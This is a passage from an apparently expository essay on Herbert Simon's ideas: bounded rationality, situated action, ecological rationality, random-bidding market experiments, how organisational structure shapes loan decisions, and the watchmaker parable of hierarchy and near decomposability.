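Simon's second hedge was to count what a person remembers as part of the environment. Suppose a grandmaster and a beginner look at the same chessboard and choose very different moves. If memory belongs to the environment, the players are in different environments, so their moves are no evidence against Simon, even though most people would say that the difference lies in the players. Simon could give the same reply about any difference in what people have learned. To that extent, the second hedge makes his claim true by definition.

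Part of the claim can still be tested. Simon held that, apart from what people have learned, only a few built-in features limit how well their thinking fits a problem. He would be wrong if, for example, people could learn language only with elaborate inborn machinery for grammar, or if people with the same knowledge and goals still reasoned in very different ways. The claim would be empty only if he also counted those built-in limits as part of the environment. He had come close to doing so when he suggested that part of the environment may lie within the skin, but in the 1968 lecture he treated such limits as part of the agent.

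The second hedge also makes it harder to use the ant to argue for one remedy over another. If memory is part of the environment, a manager changes a clerk's environment by sending the clerk on a course as well as by requiring a second signature. Evidence that "the environment" explains behaviour then gives no reason to prefer signatures to courses. In his Nobel lecture, in a passage that Callebaut quotes, Simon instead listed long-term memory and the capacity to learn alongside the conditions that the environment imposes. That version is easier to test, because an experimenter can vary what people know separately from the situation they are in.

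Accounts of Simon's ant often omit his condition that behaviour reflects the environment only to the extent that the agent adapts well, and only in the light of its goals. Two walkers who cope perfectly with the sand on a beach will still take different paths if one is going home and the other is collecting shells. If an ant gets stuck in a hollow, its behaviour reveals the ant's own limits. Simon wrote that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour depends on the agent in only one respect, its goals. Goals therefore become more important as an agent's limits recede, which matters for capable AI systems.

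### The dispute over situated action

By the 1980s some researchers thought that Simon's kind of psychology paid too little attention to the world outside the head. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system compared their actions with its designers' plan, but it could detect only a few of those actions and often missed misunderstandings. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource and work out what to do as they go along. A canoeist may plan a route down the rapids, but she still has to respond to the current. Researchers who took this view called it *situated action*. Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to what they sensed, without consulting a detailed internal map.

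Simon and Alonso Vera replied in 1993, objecting to the more extreme view that researchers should study behaviour only in complex, real situations. They accepted that thinking depends on its surroundings, which Simon had been arguing since 1956. But no organism, they wrote, "ever deals with the real-world situation in its full complexity". The philosopher John Haugeland described our contact with the environment as extremely dense at every moment, in both directions. Miłkowski contrasts this with Vera and Simon's view that organisms can take in and use only a limited part of the information around them. The creature in the maze is an extreme example of this limit, since all that matters to it is whether the few points in view hold food.

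They also disagreed about symbols. Vera and Simon called any pattern that stands for something a symbol, including a pattern of nerve signals that stands for a cat. On this definition, even a robot without a map uses symbols if some state inside it stands for the wall ahead. The definition made it easy for Vera and Simon to fit situated action into their theory, but it also made the theory less informative. If nearly every internal state that tracks the world is a symbol, saying that minds use symbols rules out very little. Miłkowski broadly sides with Simon but still calls Simon's treatment of symbols vague and underspecified.

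The critics had a good point about the computer models, because Newell and Simon's programs for chess and letter puzzles received each problem already translated into symbols and could not scan a page or write down a carried digit. Their case for dismissing laboratory tasks altogether was weaker, because Newell and Simon could discover how much solvers differed only by giving everyone the same sum. A researcher who follows one person through an ordinary day at work sees much more of the environment, but has trouble telling which parts of it matter.

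Miłkowski recommends that a model include only the features of the body and surroundings that affect the thinking under study. For the letter puzzle, the model should include the pencil and paper, which reduce the load on short-term memory, but can leave out the colour of the desk. This is sensible advice, although a researcher may not know in advance which features matter.

The ant later became a favourite example for philosophers who went further than Suchman. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that when a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook, the notebook should count as part of his mind. Simon had done the opposite, placing even ordinary memories outside the thinker. Both views predict the same thing about where the man will go when he looks up an address. They differ on whether improving the notebook changes the man or his surroundings.

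### The two blades of the scissors

In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the actor's computing abilities as the other. This comparison gives the agent more weight than his example of the ant does. Callebaut writes that critics of bounded rationality often overlook the relationship between task and actor, and treat bounded rationality as a theory about the limits of the mind alone.

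The creature in the maze shows why the effects of the environment are hard to separate from those of the agent's own abilities. The table gives the creature's chance of starving before its next meal when one point in 10,000 holds food and its reserves last 100 steps.

| Steps it can see ahead | One path onwards | Three paths onwards | Ten paths onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 2 | 99% | 92% | 37.5% |
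| 3 | 99% | 77% | 0.006% |

Better sight hardly helps the creature in a corridor without branches, but it saves the creature's life in a maze with ten paths at every point. Someone who had studied only corridors would conclude that eyesight doesn't matter, and someone who had studied only ten-path mazes would conclude that it matters more than almost anything else. As with the clerks and their offices, how much of the creature's survival is due to its eyes depends on which eyes and mazes we compare.

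The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research programme on Herbert Simon's scissors metaphor, in which the mind and the environment are the two blades that together shape behaviour. They call a rule of thumb *ecologically rational* to the extent that it suits the environment in which people use it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. At the University of Chicago, 62% gave the correct answer, San Diego. In Germany, where many students had never heard of San Antonio, all of them answered correctly. The German students could simply pick the city they recognised. This rule works because people hear more about large cities than about small ones. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the rule would now give the wrong answer.

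Knowing less can also help over a whole quiz. Imagine that a quiz draws pairs at random from 100 cities, and that a player recognises 50 of them. In about half the pairs she recognises exactly one city. Suppose that the recognised city is the larger one 80% of the time, that she is right 60% of the time when she knows both cities, and that she guesses when she knows neither. Her expected score is

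0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 = 0.676,

or about 68%. A player who recognises all 100 cities but knows no more about them can never use the rule and scores 60%. The advantage disappears if recognition is a poor guide to size. If the recognised city is larger only half the time, the first player's score falls to about 52%.

People do not always assume that a city they recognise is larger than one they don't. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2003 that students often judged invented cities to be larger than real towns they recognised and knew to be small. This fits the idea that people use methods suited to their surroundings, but it counts against the claim that recognition alone determines their choice. Like resource-rational explanations, ecological ones become too flexible if researchers can choose the environment after seeing the behaviour. They are more convincing when researchers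 measure the environment first, for example by checking how often the more famous of two cities is larger.

Gigerenzer's work also provides some evidence for the design version. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The problem is easier when it is stated in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so about 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested people on a range of such problems, and the share of correct solutions rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with counts. Psychologists disagree about why counts help, but the improvement came from changing how the problems were presented,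 without any training in statistics. More than half of the answers were still wrong.

### Markets of traders who bid at random

Simon recalled that architecture students were astonished when he told them that medieval cities had mostly grown out of many separate decisions, because they assumed that a pattern required a planner. Economists have long argued that markets can also form patterns without a planner, and in 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much thought this requires from individual traders.

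Gode and Sunder used a *double auction*, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. The traders were students in some markets and computer programs in others. The programs, which Gode and Sunder called "zero-intelligence" traders, named prices at random. Some could name any price in a wide range, while others could not buy above their value or sell below their cost.

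Over five markets, the students realised an average of about 98% of the largest possible gain from trade. The random traders realised about 99% with the budget rule and about 78% without it, so removing the rule made far more difference than replacing the students with random traders. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Simon cited simulated markets of this kind as support, at least under some circumstances, for Friedrich Hayek's view that markets work because each participant needs to know so little.

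Traders who ignore their own losses can still reach 78% efficiency because efficiency depends on who ends up with the goods, and prices only move money between traders. If all eight traders in Chupilkin's small market made a deal, the buyers' values would total 310 and the sellers' costs 225. The gain of 85 would be 71% of the maximum, whatever prices they paid. The budget rule helps because a buyer who values the good at 50 can't bid 60, but one who values it at 100 can, so the best bid tends to come from someone who values the good highly.

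The budget rule could be seen as part of the market or as part of the trader. Gode and Sunder imposed it on the programs from outside, and a real exchange might do the same by checking traders' funds. But a person usually refuses to sell at a loss because she wants to make money, so for her the rule is part of how she decides. If we count it as a trait of the trader, the twenty points are evidence that a small amount of individual rationality matters a great deal.

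The form of the auction doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Chupilkin's version of the double auction, the language model Gemini captured only 35% of the possible gain, far less than Gode and Sunder's random traders did in theirs. The comparison is rough because the two auctions differed in some details. The random traders may have done better because they kept making new random offers and never held out for a better price, so they were likely to get another chance at a trade they had missed.

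In Gode and Sunder's markets, the random traders' prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand, much as human traders' prices do. *Zero Is Not Enough*, a 1997 reply by Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, showed that this depended on the particular values and costs in those markets. Suppose ten sellers each have a cost of 50 and five buyers each value the good at 100. According to economic theory, sellers without a buyer will undercut the others until the price is close to 50. Random traders with the budget rule will make deals anywhere between 50 and 100. Every deal creates a gain of 50, so five deals give an efficiency of 100%, but the sellers keep much of the money that the buyers would have saved under competition.

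Cliff and Bruten then tested programs that could learn a little. Each program raised or lowered its target profit margin in response to the latest bids, asking prices and trades. With these programs, prices settled close to the theoretical level even in markets where random bidding had failed.

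## How an organisation shapes what its members decide

An employee has far more to go on than a trader in a double auction, who has little besides other people's bids and asking prices. The people around her give her targets, files, instructions and opinions about which customers are worth the trouble. Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that organisations steer their members mainly by supplying such material, from which the members draw their own conclusions.

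He called each piece a *decision premise*, a fact or value that a member takes as given when deciding. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes his example of a park foreman who must choose between cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and clearing up. The foreman's value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that lawmakers and the public expect. His factual premises are his budget, his methods of work and what each job costs. If the city decides that places to play matter more than neat lawns, he will probably use his crew differently, even though nobody has told him where to send it and his character hasn't changed.

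In *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989), Simon defined a role as a set of prescribed premises rather than prescribed behaviours. The premises specify where the role's holder should look for information, which goals to pursue and how to reason about them, much as a written role does for an agent in an AI organisation. Two people in the same role may still act differently, because each also brings their own premises.

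Simon wrote that if people were perfectly rational, the theory of administration would consist of one rule: choose the available alternative that best achieves your goals. But their rationality has limits, which depend partly on the organisation around them. He therefore gave administrators the task of designing surroundings in which each member decides as rationally as is practicable. This is an early form of the design version of the structural claim. Simon measured rationality here by the organisation's own goals, so members who carried out a fraud effectively for their organisation would count as rational.

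### One loan application in two banks

Suppose a baker asks for a loan of $60,000. Her shop lost money last year because she closed it for three months to install a second oven, and she has since signed a contract to supply a hotel. At a small local bank, the loan officer visits the shop, sees the oven, reads the contract and approves the loan. Now suppose the same officer, just as careful and just as sympathetic to the baker, works at a large national bank. She receives the application as a file of accounts, and the manual requires a profit in each of the last two years, so she turns the baker down.

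The two banks divide the work differently. Nobody can calculate what one loan will do to a bank's profits over ten years, so managers break the goal of long-term profit into smaller goals that people can pursue. The local officer has to find customers who will prosper and repay. At the national bank, a sales team finds the customers, and the officer's unit has to keep losses from bad loans below $2 million a year. The unit can refuse good customers and still meet that target. James March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) developed this part of the theory. As *Organizational Decisions in the Lab* (2020) explains, March and Simon saw the division of labour as a way for many people to solve a problem together. But each person then works on a smaller problem than the real one, and may solve it at the others' expense.

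Authority also supplies premises. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), which he reworked as a chapter of the 1947 book, Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever she lets another person's decision guide her, whatever she thinks of its merits. Authority therefore depends partly on the person who obeys. The officer will stop lending to restaurants if head office tells her to, but she would probably refuse an order to forge a customer's accounts. Simon called the range of orders a person will follow her *zone of acceptance*, adapting an idea from the business executive Chester Barnard.

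The two-year rule in the manual is a standard procedure. Somebody at the national bank once studied which borrowers default, so its officers can follow the rule without studying the question again. The rule also gives an officer no reason to ask why the bakery lost money. Lines of communication determine whether she could find out. At the local bank, she learns about the hotel contract on her visit and about the baker's reputation from a colleague down the corridor. The national bank's form has no space for information about an oven.

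Training gives people premises in advance, so nobody has to issue an order each time. Simon's example was the United States Forest Service, which recruited from forestry schools whose graduates already shared its values and even knew some of its standard procedures. Loyalty especially affects values. Simon defined identifying with a group as weighing one's options by their consequences for that group. After a few years in the credit unit, the officer may feel defeated by every default and hardly notice the good customers who went elsewhere. The two administrators in Milwaukee may have formed their different ideas of a playground in the same way.

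These channels can conflict. An officer who trained at the local bank may keep visiting customers after she moves to the national one, and find ways around the manual's rules.

Textbooks of the 1930s offered general rules for such matters, but Simon complained that the rules, like proverbs, came in contradictory pairs. One rule was to have each supervisor oversee only a few people, and another was to keep the number of levels low. Suppose an organisation has 4,096 clerks. If each supervisor oversees four people, it needs six levels of supervisors above the clerks, and if each oversees sixteen, it needs three. Neither rule helps a manager choose between these structures. Simon was equally doubtful about the rule that everyone should have a single boss. A school accountant who answers only to an educator cannot take orders about accounting from the finance department, which knows more about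 it.

### Conclusions go up and the evidence stays behind

The number of levels matters partly because people shorten a case when they pass it on. March and Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on the conclusions instead of the evidence. Suppose the national bank lets its officer visit the baker and refer the case to a regional manager. She has seen the oven, wondered whether the hotel will renew its contract, and noticed the baker hesitate over a question about debts. On the form she gives the bakery's management 6 out of 7. The manager sees only the 6, which he can trust or disregard but cannot correct, because he doesn't know what went into it. This gives the officer considerable influence despite her junior rank.

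Sending the evidence along with the conclusion takes a lot of time and work. American law requires government agencies to keep records and give reasons so that courts can review their decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles. Officials took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

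Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, measured how a bank's use of a loan officer's judgement changes when the decision is made higher in the hierarchy. They studied the files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, one of 26 loan officers collected audited accounts and scored matters such as the quality of management from 1 to 7. Someone at one of five levels, the lowest being the officer herself, made the final decision. Rules in the bank's manual set that level before she began her detailed research, based on facts such as the size of the loan and the client's credit record.

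Liberti and Mian compared clients whose files were prepared by the same officer but whose loans were approved at different levels. Approvers at the top three levels gave more weight to the accounts and less to the officer's scores than those below them did. Approval at these levels raised a client's credit line by about 8% for every tenth of a standard deviation its accounts were above average, and lowered it by about 7% for every tenth the officer's scores were above average. So a client with accounts a tenth below average and scores a tenth above would lose roughly 15% relative to a client who was average on both.

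The change came abruptly between the second and third levels. Second-level approvers always worked in the loan officer's branch, while those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, 17 clients had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The approvers in the officer's branch relied much more on the officer's scores, so distance seems to matter more than rank alone.

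This is good evidence that organisation affects how people use information, although it falls short of the imaginary case of the baker because different people made the decisions, even though the same officer gathered the facts. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference between levels in clients' later defaults or profits, so they could not say that the distant approvers decided worse. Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 makes those outcomes a poor test of the decisions.

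Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, found clearer costs at an Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. The bank added a layer of management to any branch whose business stayed above a threshold for eight quarters in a row. For loans small enough for the lowest layer to approve, they compared these branches with others in the same district. After a branch gained a layer, its new lending fell by 9.9%, delinquencies on its loans rose by 30%, and the size of its loans became more uniform. Changes of branch manager did not explain these results. Larger loans improved because the branch could now approve them instead of sending them to a regional office, but those gains did not make up for the losses on small loans. The bank as a whole may still have benefited, since the change freed people in its regional offices for other work.

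### Executives who read the same case

Uncertainty absorption affects what reaches a decision-maker. Simon also thought that people in different departments notice different things in the same material. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn reported a test in which 23 executives from one manufacturing company read a long case about a steel firm. Each executive wrote down the firm's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first. Their instructor had reminded them to think like the head of the whole company.

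| Department | Executives | Named sales as the main problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 13% |

Outside the sales department, 5 of 17 executives (29%) named sales. Four of the five production executives named the firm's organisation instead. If department made no difference, the six sales executives would still give at least five of the ten "sales" answers about 3.5% of the time. The three accountants seem to be an exception. Dearborn and Simon pointed out that they analysed product profitability and often dealt with the sales staff. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the answers. The study also has the same weakness as the Milwaukee case, because people who already think about customers may choose careers in sales.

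Later researchers had trouble reproducing the result. James Walsh reached a different conclusion in a study of managers in the 1980s. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study, found that top executives' experience in particular departments had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments. *The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) repeated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and traced the disagreement to the studies' procedures. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the experimenters encouraged them to name more. Where experience made a difference, it was mostly associated with overlooking certain problems rather than noticing more of the familiar ones.

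This leaves Simon's account of loyalty with less support than textbooks sometimes suggest. A sales executive may put sales first when she is allowed to name only one problem and still be able to see the others. But how the experimenters asked the question changed what managers reported, which is itself an effect of structure. A chief executive who wants to hear about more than sales could start by asking each department for five problems instead of one.

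### Firms as coalitions

Simon's loan officer and park foreman work towards goals set by someone else. Richard Cyert and March asked how a firm comes to have goals. *Administrative Behavior: Laying the Foundations for Cyert and March* describes their book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) as the culmination of work that began with Simon's 1947 book. Simon had already described an organisation as an exchange in which customers, owners and employees each contribute something in return for something they want. Cyert and March went further and described the firm as a *coalition* of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, whose demands partly conflict.

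The members of a coalition seldom settle their conflicts permanently. Suppose the sales department of a furniture maker wants at least 500 tables in stock so that it never loses an order, and the finance department wants no more than 400 because storage is expensive. After a spring of lost orders, the managers build up stock. After an autumn of high storage bills, they cut it. They deal with each complaint as it arrives and never work out the best number of tables. In 1955 Simon had suggested that a group could choose by setting a minimum for each member, but here no stock level satisfies both departments, so the managers attend to them in turn. In good years the firm can also pay its members more than they need to stay. Cyert and March called this surplus *organisational slack*, and it gives managers something to cut before conflicts become serious.

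They also theorised that a firm begins to search for alternatives when results fall below an aspiration level, and that it starts close to the symptom and to what people are already doing. If defaults rise at one branch of the national bank, its managers will first check whether staff there are following the manual. They may question the two-year rule much later, if at all. When results are satisfactory, nobody searches, and the bank may keep refusing good bakers for years.

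Some of the best evidence for the theory concerns routines. Cyert, March and a colleague studied how one department of a large store set its prices. Its normal rule was to divide an item's cost by 0.6 and round the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item costing $3.60 would sell for $5.95. A computer model built from rules like this one predicted 188 of 197 regular prices to the cent. Knowing the buyer's personality or estimating the demand for each item would have told an observer who knew the rule little more. But the study covered one department doing a repetitive job, so it is little evidence of whether coalitions choose goals in the way Cyert and March thought.

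### How an organisation learns

Rules like the store's can outlast the people who wrote them, but Simon argued in a 1991 paper on organisational learning that "all learning takes place inside individual human heads". An organisation can learn only when its members learn or when new members bring knowledge it did not have. He wanted researchers to specify who knows something and where, because knowledge in one department is useless to a decision-maker in another who never hears of it. March published a mathematical model of organisational learning in the same year.

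Simon still thought that a pattern could outlast the people who started it, and illustrated this with a thought experiment. In one group of five, members share information through a coordinator. In another group of five, members sit in a circle and each communicates only with their two neighbours. Once both groups are used to this, the experimenter lets all the members of each group talk to one another. Simon expected each group to keep its old pattern under time pressure. The experimenter then swaps one member of the first group with one member of the second, waits a few rounds, and swaps another pair, until all ten people have changed groups. Simon predicted that the groups would keep their patterns throughout, so the people who began with a coordinator would end up passing messages round a circle.

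This experiment includes the office swap that the Milwaukee case lacked. If it worked, it would show that a position can determine how someone communicates, regardless of how they communicated before. Simon believed somebody had run the experiment, but he could not find the reference, so the result remains a prediction. The prediction also depends on replacing people slowly, because if all five members left on the same day, nobody would be there to teach the newcomers.

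Simon took staff turnover seriously because most of an organisation's memory is in people's heads, and those who leave take both useful and outdated knowledge with them. Files help preserve knowledge, and he expected computer programs that captured experts' knowledge to help more. Turnover is especially disruptive for an organisation that differs from its surroundings. The Forest Service could hire people who already thought like foresters, but a university with an unusual idea of education has to retrain nearly everyone it hires.

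Managers sometimes prefer to replace people. U.S. Steel had long seen itself as a company that made money by producing steel efficiently. When it moved much of its capital into oil, its managers needed to think more like investment bankers. Simon observed that in such cases it is often cheaper and quicker to replace experts than to re-educate them. This counts against using his work to argue that changing the structure is always the better remedy, since here the new structure required different people.

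### Incentives and power

Many economists would explain the two banks' behaviour by incentives rather than premises. In *agency theory*, an employer hires an agent who knows more about the work and has interests of her own, and then designs pay and supervision so that she gains by serving the employer. On this account, the national bank's officer refuses the baker because a default would cost her a bonus. She also gathers less information when someone else will make the decision, since her effort may go to waste.

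This explanation competes with Simon's account of premises but is consistent with the structural claim, because a bonus scheme is as much a part of structure as a manual. The evidence from banks supports both explanations to some extent. In earlier work, Liberti had found that loan officers with more formal authority put more effort into gathering information that is hard to verify, as agency theory predicts. In the Argentine study, however, officers had already lost the final say at the second level, yet approvers there gave the officers' scores as much weight as before. The effect at higher levels was also smaller for officers who had been at the bank for at least seven years, whom senior colleagues had had time to get to know. Both findings are easier to explain by a problem of communication than by a lack of effort, though Liberti and Mian did not set out to decide between the two.

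The role of incentives is clearer in the Indian study. Where bribery in banking was common, adding a layer of management did much less harm. An officer who takes bribes for loans may know his customers well, and better information will not make him honest, but a second person who has to approve the loan may restrain him. An extra layer that hinders an honest branch can therefore be a useful safeguard in a corrupt one.

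Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, did not deny that rewards matter, but he called explanations based only on self-interest and unequal information "seriously incomplete", because they omit authority, identification and coordination. Employees who do only what the rules demand can severely slow an office's work, which is why unions use working to rule as a protest. The economist Kreps agrees about workplaces that depend on committed staff, and judges agency theory to be "of negative help" in understanding their motivation. But commitment does not make everyone's interests the same, and even the Carnegie group's own research led to work on managers' discretion. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, notes that Oliver Williamson's dissertation on the subject grew out of the project on the behavioural theory of the firm.

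*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a critical review of Simon's book, is mainly about conflict. Simon assumed that members of an organisation direct their behaviour towards its objectives, which the reviewer thinks a theory should explain rather than assume. To show how specialists can contribute to a plan without lines of authority getting in the way, Simon cited an account of how the British navy designed a battleship after the First World War. The reviewer contrasts this with the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann interfered with Patrick Blackett's efforts to put anti-submarine warfare on a scientific basis. Naidu's *What Simon Says* reads Simon's later work more favourably and stresses its attention to how organisations allocate power and authority.

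One of Simon's own cases supports the critics. In 1948 he watched officials set up the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's programme of aid to Western Europe. Some saw its task as supplying goods to allies, as in wartime, others as investment banking, and others as correcting the balance of trade. Each view implied a different set of jobs. Supporters of the balance-of-trade view circulated a persuasive document that set out what their view meant for the organisation. The units that held other views also got no new staff, and declined. Premises mattered, since the officials were fighting over which ones newcomers would learn, but the outcome also depended on who controlled hiring.

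## Why complex systems are built in parts, and when the parts can be studied alone

The Marshall Plan agency consisted of units with their own staff and their own idea of the job, much as the national bank consists of branches, teams and officers. To find out why the bank refuses bakers, we could study the whole bank, the credit unit or a single loan officer. Studying the officer alone is easiest, but the results may not hold when she works with her colleagues. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems consist of parts, and how much of the rest of the system we can ignore when we study one part. By a complex system he meant, roughly, a large number of parts whose interactions make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws they follow.

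At the time, a movement called general systems theory was looking for principles that would hold for physical, biological and social systems alike. In *The Architect of Complexity*, Levin describes Simon as intrigued by this project but cautious. Simon warned that an analogy between, say, a cell and a firm might be superficial, and he left specialists to judge whether his ideas applied in their fields.

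He proposed that complex systems often take the form of a *hierarchy*, a system made of subsystems that have their own subsystems, down to some lowest level. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, families form villages, and sentences form paragraphs and chapters. The lowest level depends partly on the investigator's purpose. An astronomer may treat a star as a single unit, while a nuclear physicist looks inside the atom.

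In everyday use, "hierarchy" suggests a chain of command. Simon called that a "formal hierarchy", and his own definition of hierarchy did not require one. Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, complains that Simon tended to rank hierarchy above markets. In a comment on Foss, Joe Mahoney replies that Simon's definition leaves open whether authority or a market coordinates the parts. Lane (2006), in *Hierarchy, Complexity, Society*, points out that an army contains two kinds of hierarchy: soldiers ordered by rank form a chain of command, while platoons are nested within companies and companies within regiments. Simon was mainly interested in the nested kind.

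### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why hierarchies are so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go. If he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora fits ten parts together into a stable unit, then ten of those units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the unit he is working on. Hora prospers, and Tempus eventually loses his shop.

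Suppose there is a probability *p* = 0.01 that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens in about 44 of every million attempts. Hora completes about nine out of ten of the units he starts, but he needs 111 of them for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself). Simon compared the two by multiplying three ratios:

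(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000.

The first ratio accounts for Hora's larger number of assemblies. The second compares the work each watchmaker loses to a call, about 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. The last accounts for Tempus needing about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete an assembly. On this estimate, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That is about twice the true figure. The calculation charges Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although most of his attempts succeed and take all ten parts. To get the exact answer, count each attempt to add a part as one step, and let *E*ₙ be the expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of *n* parts. Once the watchmaker has *n* − 1 parts in place, he needs one more step. With probability *p* the phone rings during that step and he has to start from nothing. So

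*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ,

and, since an assembly of no parts takes no steps,

*E*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*.

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each unit, or about 1,170 for the watch, so Tempus needs roughly 2,000 times as many. If each step takes a minute, Hora finishes in about 20 hours, while Tempus works day and night for nearly four and a half years.

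The argument survives the correction, but it depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's steps for each of Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

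When nobody interrupts the two watchmakers, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to fit his units together. So the better design depends on the environment, as does whether good eyesight or a recognition rule helps.

Simon used the watchmaker parable to think about evolution. Molecules drift together and usually drift apart again, but some form combinations that last. Without anyone intending it, these combinations accumulate and become the material for larger ones, so complex forms appear much sooner if there are stable forms along the way. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because, of all possible complex forms, they are "the ones that have the time to evolve". He did not take his numbers seriously as estimates for biology, though he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of building in stages. He also suggested, half-playfully, that the argument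 might apply to empires. Alexander the Great assembled his from large existing states, and after his death it broke up into some of the same pieces.

The calculation supports a narrower conclusion than Simon drew, however. Hora does well because his work has stable stopping points, which need not be nested. If Tempus redesigned his watch as a chain that held together after every part, he would lose only one step per call. He would finish in about 1,000/0.99 = 1,010 steps, which is faster than Hora. Some materials grow this way, such as nylon, which is a long chain of identical units. Simon counted chains as extreme hierarchies, in which each system divides into only one subsystem. This keeps chains from being counterexamples to his claim that evolution favours hierarchies, but it makes the claim less informative, since a chain has none of the nested structure of cells and organs.

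The parable also fits firms less well than molecules. Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, credit Simon with observing that the parts of an economy usually come from dividing something that was once whole. The national bank's sales team and credit unit may have begun as one lender who did both jobs, and the interruptions in the parable don't explain why the bank split the work.

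### Dividing a problem

Another of Simon's examples explains the split better. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. Simon thought that people solve hard problems in much the same way, by recognising partial results that are worth keeping.

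The method works this well because the dials are independent. If two of them click only when both are right, that pair takes about 5,000 attempts, and the total rises from 500 to 5,400. If all ten dials are paired this way, the total rises to 25,000. That is still far fewer attempts than trying every combination would take, but each connection between parts reduces the benefit of dividing the problem.

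Managers who divide a bank into units have to guess which parts are independent. Egidi and Marengo argue that they almost inevitably overlook some connections and so introduce systematic mistakes. Suppose the sales team and the credit unit can each adopt a new application form. The bank earns $5 million a year if both keep the old form and $8 million if both change, but only $2 million if just one changes, because their files no longer match. Each unit tries the new form alone, sees profits fall and goes back to the old one. Both units interpret their own trials correctly, but the bank never finds the better arrangement.

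Dividing a system into weakly linked parts can also make it safer to experiment with. Most changes are for the worse, so a system that improves by trial and error has to survive many mistakes, and weak links help keep the damage local. But the choice of parts limits what the system can become. Egidi and Marengo imagine giving monkeys tiles printed with English words instead of pencils and paper. The monkeys are then far more likely to produce a line of Shakespeare by accident, but they can no longer draw.

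### A building with rooms and cubicles

A system is nearly decomposable when the links within its groups are strong and the links between them are weak. Simon illustrated this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but some rooms are still much warmer than others. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

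One can describe this with a matrix, a table that lists the cubicles along the top and side and gives the rate at which heat flows between each pair per degree of temperature difference. Simon's example had eight cubicles in three rooms. He gave neighbouring cubicles in the same room a rate of 100, neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall a rate of 1 or 2, and cubicles with no common wall a rate of zero. If the list keeps each room's cubicles together, all the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal. A matrix of this form is *nearly decomposable*.

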